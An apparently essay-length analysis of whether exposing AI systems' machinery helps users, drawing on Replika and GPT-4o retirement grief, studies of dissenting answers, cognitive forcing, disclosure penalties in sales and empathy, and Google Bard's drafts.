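On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users now told them "let's change the subject". Many users described heartbreak and rejection on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company gave people who had signed up before February the option of restoring their old companions.

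De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared users' posts from before and after the update and found signs of mourning and worse mental health. They suggest that users felt they had lost their original companion because its personality had changed. In a separate survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing the companion more than losing any other technology. These were committed users, though, and the 101 who answered the questions about closeness came from Reddit groups about Replika.

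This was a poor test of exposure because the company revealed its control and took away intimacy at the same time. People may have mourned that loss while learning nothing new about the machine. Those who deleted the app without much distress also had little reason to post about it, so the posts could overstate how common distress was. They could also understate it, since *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that people who expect ridicule may play down their distress.

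The posts therefore can't show what share of users detached. But many people who had just seen how thoroughly the company controlled their companions asked for the old ones back. They treated the change as an injury to a companion rather than as proof that they had never had a companion.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The second case is GPT-4o, a general assistant. It was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed access for most users. OpenAI brought it back as an option after protests, then permanently retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

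Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first #keep4o protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work or other tasks. For one user, a companion called Rui could exist only on the old model: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another wrote a farewell that began "Rest in latent space, my love". Latent space is a term for the numerical representations inside a model, so this user had evidently picked up some technical vocabulary.

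Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement, even though users knew it was coming. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, about 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies. Only about 2% of all the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives.

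The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and users who had calmly switched to GPT-5 had no reason to join in. People may also exaggerate their grief in public to put pressure on a company. Still, the posts show that people can grieve for a model that its maker sold as a general assistant, and some did so while correctly describing it as a model.

In about 800 Reddit posts on the loss of AI companions, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found a pattern that seems to support premise 4b. Users who called the companion "he" or "she", named it and described it as a partner tended to express intense grief, while those who wrote about it as a tool were mostly annoyed. But the researchers judged both the anthropomorphism and the grief from the same posts, and grieving people are likely to use the language of relationships. Such language also doesn't prove that users believe the companion is more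 than a machine. The man who had played the prince called his knight both "she" and lines of code in the same sentence.

Some users chose to leave, and they seemed to find closure more easily. The prince left because the game was taking time from his family. Another user's companion had helped her realise she was transgender, and she left because she wanted to live openly offline instead of "hiding in a digital space". Neither left because they had discovered the companion was a machine.

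### A self behind the glitch

When a loving companion suddenly turns cold, a user might infer that the love was only ever output, or that the real companion is still there and something is stopping her from speaking. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found many posts that made the second inference. One user wrote that an upgrade to Anthropic's Claude had possessed a companion so that she could no longer speak as herself. Others described companions as "trapped behind the Safety Layer".

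Some of these users were partly right about the mechanism. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional subject, even if the user had chosen a specific one. Someone who noticed an abrupt change of tone and suspected rerouting had noticed a real feature of the system. This didn't end the belief in a companion, because the user could attribute the cold replies to the safety system and the warm ones to the companion.

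This way of sorting replies makes the belief very hard to disprove, because users take a warm reply as evidence that she is there and a cold one as evidence that the company is interfering. They can even treat a missing feature as evidence of an inner life. One user discussed a memory upgrade with a companion and concluded that the upgrade was "something she deeply wants for her own sake".

The belief can also keep people attached for longer. Users who blamed the platform often tried to rescue the companion by rewording prompts or moving old conversations to another service. One kept feeding archived chats and letters into a chatbot, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again", and described this as an addiction. Users who thought the companion herself had changed were more likely to look back on the relationship as over. Poonsiriwong and colleagues didn't follow these people over time,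 so they can't show that blaming the platform caused the longer struggle.

Make-believe could explain some of the same posts. One user complained that the bot kept "slipping my ai partners out of character". This user seems to distinguish the software from the characters it plays, and to want the performance to continue. A designer who pointed out that it was a performance would be telling the user something they already seem to know.

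Several ways of showing users the machinery could therefore backfire. If an intent disclosure revealed that the company had told Mia to keep the man talking, he might turn against the company and feel sorry for Mia. If the app showed him ten versions of her reply, he could take the tender ones as hers and the dull ones as the system's. Nobody appears to have tested either display on people with an established companion, but the users who saw a captive behind the safety layer had interpreted the signs of the machinery they noticed on their own in much the same way.

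Explaining the mechanism could address the mistake by pointing out that the model produces both the warm replies and the cold ones, and that no hidden Mia writes some of them. One ChatGPT user, who had what their post called an AI family on GPT-4o, had already reached a similar understanding. They had worked out that GPT-5 could inherit the family's memories but was "literally a different neural network", and concluded that the new family would not be the same beings.

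## What exposure costs in usefulness and comfort

The ChatGPT user who worked out that GPT-5 couldn't bring back their AI family understood the system better, but may have lost a source of comfort. Premise 5 of the argument for exposure is that people gain more from seeing the machinery than they lose. The possible losses are that they reject correct answers, spend more time and effort on each answer, use more computing power, and get less comfort or cooperation from the system.

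### Right answers that users reject

Making users more doubtful pays off only if the system is wrong often enough when it disagrees with them. Consider only the cases in which a user's first answer differs from the system's and one of the two is right. Let $a$ be the share of these cases in which the system is right. Let $r$ be the switch rate when the system is right, and $w$ the switch rate when it is wrong. The user ends up right if she switches to a right answer or sticks to her own against a wrong one, so her final accuracy is

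$$ar + (1-a)(1-w)$$

In Lee and colleagues' experiment on Nobel laureates, both switch rates were about 95% when the passages agreed. When one of three passages disagreed, they were 71% for right answers and 69% for wrong ones. These rates give

$$\text{Passages agree:}\quad 0.95a + 0.05(1-a) = 0.05 + 0.90a$$

$$\text{One disagrees:}\quad 0.71a + 0.31(1-a) = 0.31 + 0.40a$$

| Share of disagreements in which the system is right | Final accuracy, passages agree | Final accuracy, one disagrees |
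|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 43% |
| 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 70% | 68% | 59% |
| 90% | 86% | 67% |
| 99% | 94% | 71% |

A dissenting passage therefore helps only when $a$ is below 0.52. At 0.9, it lowers accuracy from 86% to 67%.

These switch rates come from small groups, so the 69% could plausibly be as low as 44% or as high as 86%. With the other rates unchanged, that range would put the break-even point between 0.68 and 0.27. Even 0.68, the more favourable limit, is well below 0.9.

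The share $a$ depends on the user as well as the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 90% of two-option questions, and the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. For a novice who is right half the time, $a$ is 0.9. For an expert who is right 95% of the time, $a$ is only about 0.32, because most of their disagreements are the model's mistakes. With the same switch rates, a dissenting passage would lower accuracy on disagreements by 19 points for the novice, who needs the system more, and raise it from 34% to 44% for the expert. However, an expert would be unlikely to switch 95% of the time even without the passage.

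A display that reduces switching helps only if

$$\frac{\text{fall in switching to wrong answers}}{\text{fall in switching to right answers}} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

When $a$ is 0.9, the display has to deter people from accepting wrong answers nine times as much as it deters them from accepting right ones, and when $a$ is 0.99, 99 times as much. As models become more accurate than their users, a display that makes people doubt every answer equally does more harm.

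The result improves if users see a dissenting passage only when the system is wrong. In 100 disagreements where the system is right 90 times, showing the passage with all ten wrong answers and none of the right ones would raise accuracy from 86% to 88.6%. The gain is small because people in the experiment still switched to most wrong answers after seeing a dissenting passage. Showing it with eight of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones would leave accuracy almost unchanged, at 85.9%. People might react more strongly to a warning that had often proved right, but an experiment with one question couldn't test this.

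Lee and colleagues' own simulation seems to show the opposite, since two passages improved comprehension more as the model became more accurate. But the calculation above assumes that a dissenting passage appears every time. In the simulation, a more accurate model produced fewer conflicting passages, so most of the simulated readers saw the right answer twice. Showing three passages lowered people's opinion of the AI by about as much when it was very accurate as when it wasn't. Lee and colleagues warn that users might then fail to rely on a very capable system.

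### Time and effort

Reading several replies or following a diagram takes effort, and some designers require effort deliberately. A cognitive forcing function, for example, interrupts a quick decision so that the user thinks before accepting advice. It doesn't have to reveal how the system works, but showing users a page of conflicting replies is partly meant to have the same effect.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave advice, but failed to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. One design made people click to see the advice, another had them decide first and then let them revise their choice, and the third made them wait 30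 seconds for the advice to appear. The comparison group saw the advice and its explanation at once, sometimes with a confidence score.

| Result | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right one when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong pick | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best replacement overall | 17% | 35% | 33% |

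Forcing people to think made them follow fewer wrong suggestions, but it didn't make them more accurate overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw its advice immediately and 67% when they were forced to think. That loss seems to have roughly offset the gain from following fewer wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, even people who were forced to think did much worse than people who had no AI.

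On a five-point scale of whether they would like to use the system often, people in the experiment gave the forcing designs 3.62 and immediate advice 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the forcing designs more complex, at 2.95 compared with 2.64, but didn't find the task harder. This is a milder reaction than other researchers often suggest when they cite the experiment as evidence that people dislike the designs that protect them best. Across all the designs, though, people who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose between designs by user preference could easily pick the one that let more errors through.

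People had to choose one ingredient in that task, but someone writing with a language model can keep both her own words and the model's. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, asked 34 people to write accurate customer-support replies from a reference document, with a model suggesting text. The forcing designs required them to read the document first, highlight the relevant passages, or write their own answer before seeing the model's.

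The designs improved the replies in general but didn't significantly reduce the damage when the model invented facts. Some users had already written a correct answer and then added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. People who had to write their own answers in some tasks used more of the model's text in the others. Ashktorab and colleagues suspect they were making up for the earlier effort. If so, friction in some tasks can increase reliance in others, and a trial that measured only the tasks with friction would miss the increase.

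### Computing

The amount of extra computing depends on what the interface shows. Labels add almost none, and neither do word probabilities, which the model calculates anyway. Generating ten replies takes about ten times as many runs of the model as generating one, though the software can process the user's question once and share the result. Running the replies at the same time saves the user from waiting but doesn't reduce the computing. Models that reason before they answer need even more, since each new reply requires its own reasoning, which may be much longer than the answer.

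An application can avoid most of this expense by generating alternatives only when a user asks for them, but then she has to wait, which gives her another reason not to ask.

### Cooperation and sales

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* that people can treat a machine worse once they know what it is. In their experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately decide whether to cooperate. Each gains by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both refuse. Half the participants played with another person and half with a program that rewarded cooperation and punished prolonged refusal. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

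People cooperated 46% of the time with the program and 41% of the time with a human. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, which wiped out the program's advantage. Telling another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot like a human made almost no difference. People who cooperated less also tended to earn less in the game, so their distrust may have reduced their own earnings too.

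*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), a field experiment from the same year, found a much larger penalty. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers learned at the start that the caller was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, which would put it roughly level with an inexperienced worker. Customers were curt with it and saw it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent.

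The drop in sales hurts the company, but some customers may have been better off not buying. The drop also doesn't mean that labels always repel people. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports that disclosing ChatGPT's part in writing advertisements had a positive effect on consumers. A person still helped write those advertisements, whereas the customers on the phone were talking to a machine they hadn't chosen to talk to.

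*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy moved opinions by almost ten points on average. It made no difference whether a label attributed the messages to AI or to a human expert, though most people believed the label. This agrees with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British results. The source may matter less to people when they judge an argument than when they decide whether to cooperate or buy.

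### Feeling heard

Comfort seems to depend on who gives it. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation in their lives and later sent each a reply written by either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another participant. The researchers randomly labelled each reply as coming from one or the other. cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a statistics course that reanalyses the study's data, gives the average ratings on seven-point scales.

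| Comparison | Felt heard | Felt connected to the responder |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the reply | 5.74 | 4.71 |
| A person wrote the reply | 5.17 | 4.07 |
| Label named AI | 5.13 | 3.94 |
| Label named a person | 5.81 | 4.88 |

The AI's better wording raised people's sense of being heard by about 0.57 points, but the AI label lowered it by 0.68. Wakslak says in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects essentially cancel out. People who know their reply came from an AI feel about as heard as people who know theirs came from an untrained stranger. Those with a more positive attitude to AI reacted less strongly to the label.

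Later work has mostly confirmed this penalty. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. People found AI-generated support more empathetic when it was labeled as human, according to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports the same effect for medical advice, where readers rated replies as more empathetic when they thought a physician had written them, whoever the real author was.

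Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between human and AI empathy in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first of four studies, 152 people imagined situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, then picked a card from one of two decks, truthfully marked "HUMAN" and "AI". Across the studies, people picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox* on Michael Inzlicht's website. But when they picked the AI deck, they rated its replies as better and felt more heard. They rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI's scores come only from times when they were willing to hear from a machine. Still, the result shows that people can take comfort from a reply they know a machine produced.

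*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a much smaller experiment, in which 22 people talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. Most suspected that both were bots, but they still wrote more to Sam and found that conversation more comforting. This is some evidence against the argument that reminders could deepen attachment by encouraging people to confide in a machine. But the questions were about neutral subjects such as work and health, and people may worry more about being judged when they have something shameful to tell.

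All but one of these experiments measure what users lose from a label by comparing it with a belief, or at least a suggestion, that they are talking to a person. The man who talks to Mia doesn't believe she is a person, so an identity label would probably do little to reduce his comfort or weaken his attachment. A display that told him something new could reduce his comfort more. The designer might intend some of that loss if the comfort was keeping him from his friends. If he has no friends to turn to, the loss may not benefit him at all.

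### What people get used to

Habituation means responding less to something after meeting it repeatedly. It could lead people to stop noticing a display, which would reduce its benefits, or to get used to dealing with machines, which would reduce the penalty for disclosure.

There is some evidence for the second kind. Luo and colleagues found that sales dropped less among customers who had more experience with AI. This only compares different customers, but it suggests that the 2019 figure could be too high for people who now talk to chatbots every day. The prisoner's dilemma experiment suggests the opposite. People had 50 rounds to learn that the program was a good partner, but they kept cooperating less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human. However, 50 rounds take far less time than years of using chatbots, and the program couldn't talk.

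Neither experiment shows what happens when someone sees the same notice every day. Participants learned about their partner only once, and their reaction to that information persisted. Users will probably stop paying attention to a warning sooner if it is often false. In the earlier example with eight correct warnings and nine false ones, a user who checked each warning would find nothing wrong more than half the time.

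### Google Bard's drafts

In 2023, Google's public chatbot Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, had a "view other drafts" button that showed three responses to the same prompt. In *Try Bard and share your feedback* (2023), Google told users to choose "the best starting point". It presented the variation as a choice of drafts, not as a sign that the answer might be wrong.

In April 2023, Google announced an update to make Bard's drafts more varied (9to5Google, *Google's next Bard update brings 'more variety' to drafts*, 2023). A reviewer for Digital Trends found the drafts excellent for poems but of little use for facts. When the reviewer asked for places to have lunch in St. Louis, the other drafts swapped a few restaurants. For a question about starting a video game, they only changed the wording. Variety is useful when there are many good answers. For a factual question, other drafts help a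 user mainly when they disagree, and she has to read them all to find out whether they do.

That autumn, Bard began to show some users two drafts side by side and ask which they preferred, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bard With Side By Side Drafts* (2023). Users could say they had no preference or opt out. By then, Google was also using the drafts to collect feedback, which AI companies use to improve their models. Google renamed Bard to Gemini in 2024, and it is unclear how long the drafts lasted after that.

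The case suggests that companies will voluntarily offer the kinds of exposure that also benefit them. Drafts used more of Google's computing power, but they gave users more to choose from and gave Google information. A seller has reason to hide that its chatbot is a chatbot if disclosure cuts the chatbot's sales by four fifths. A company that wants people to come back has reason to avoid expressions of doubt, since the most effective one in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment also made people less willing to use the system again. A hospital or law firm that bears the consequences of wrong answers has more reason to want its staff to see where a system is unreliable, even if they enjoy using it less.

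### Always, on request or at risky moments

A display that is always visible reaches every user, but it takes some of their attention with every answer. Suppose a model is right on 99% of two-option questions and errs independently on each reply. Two replies to the same question would conflict only about 2% of the time. A user who always saw both would read about 98 redundant second replies for every two that signaled an error. As the model improves, conflicts become rarer, but the second reply takes just as long to read.

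Showing the machinery on request saves this effort, but the people who ask may be those who were already careful. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment on explanations and links never clicked a link. Buçinca and colleagues' results for advice on request look more promising, since that design did about as well as the other two forms of cognitive forcing. But participants in their experiment saw the question without the AI's advice until they pressed a button. Bard showed its first draft immediately and hid only the alternatives, so a user could accept that draft without pressing the button.

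A display that appears only at risky moments could avoid both problems if the software could recognise those moments. In the meal experiment, some people saw the AI's confidence only when it was low, and they did no better than people who saw ordinary explanations. Software that looks for disagreement between replies will miss errors that the model repeats every time. High stakes are easier to recognise than wrong answers. An application can detect a question about a dose of medicine without checking whether the model's answer is right, and can then show other replies or link to a reference work.

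The best time for disclosure also depends on whom the designer wants to protect. Luo and colleagues found that the chatbot lost fewer sales when it disclosed later in the call that it was a chatbot. Waiting protects the seller's revenue, but the customer listens to much of the pitch under a false impression. A companion app could hold back its notices while a user is describing a loss. If Mia later offers the man a subscription, the app could disclose her sales instructions before he decides whether to pay.
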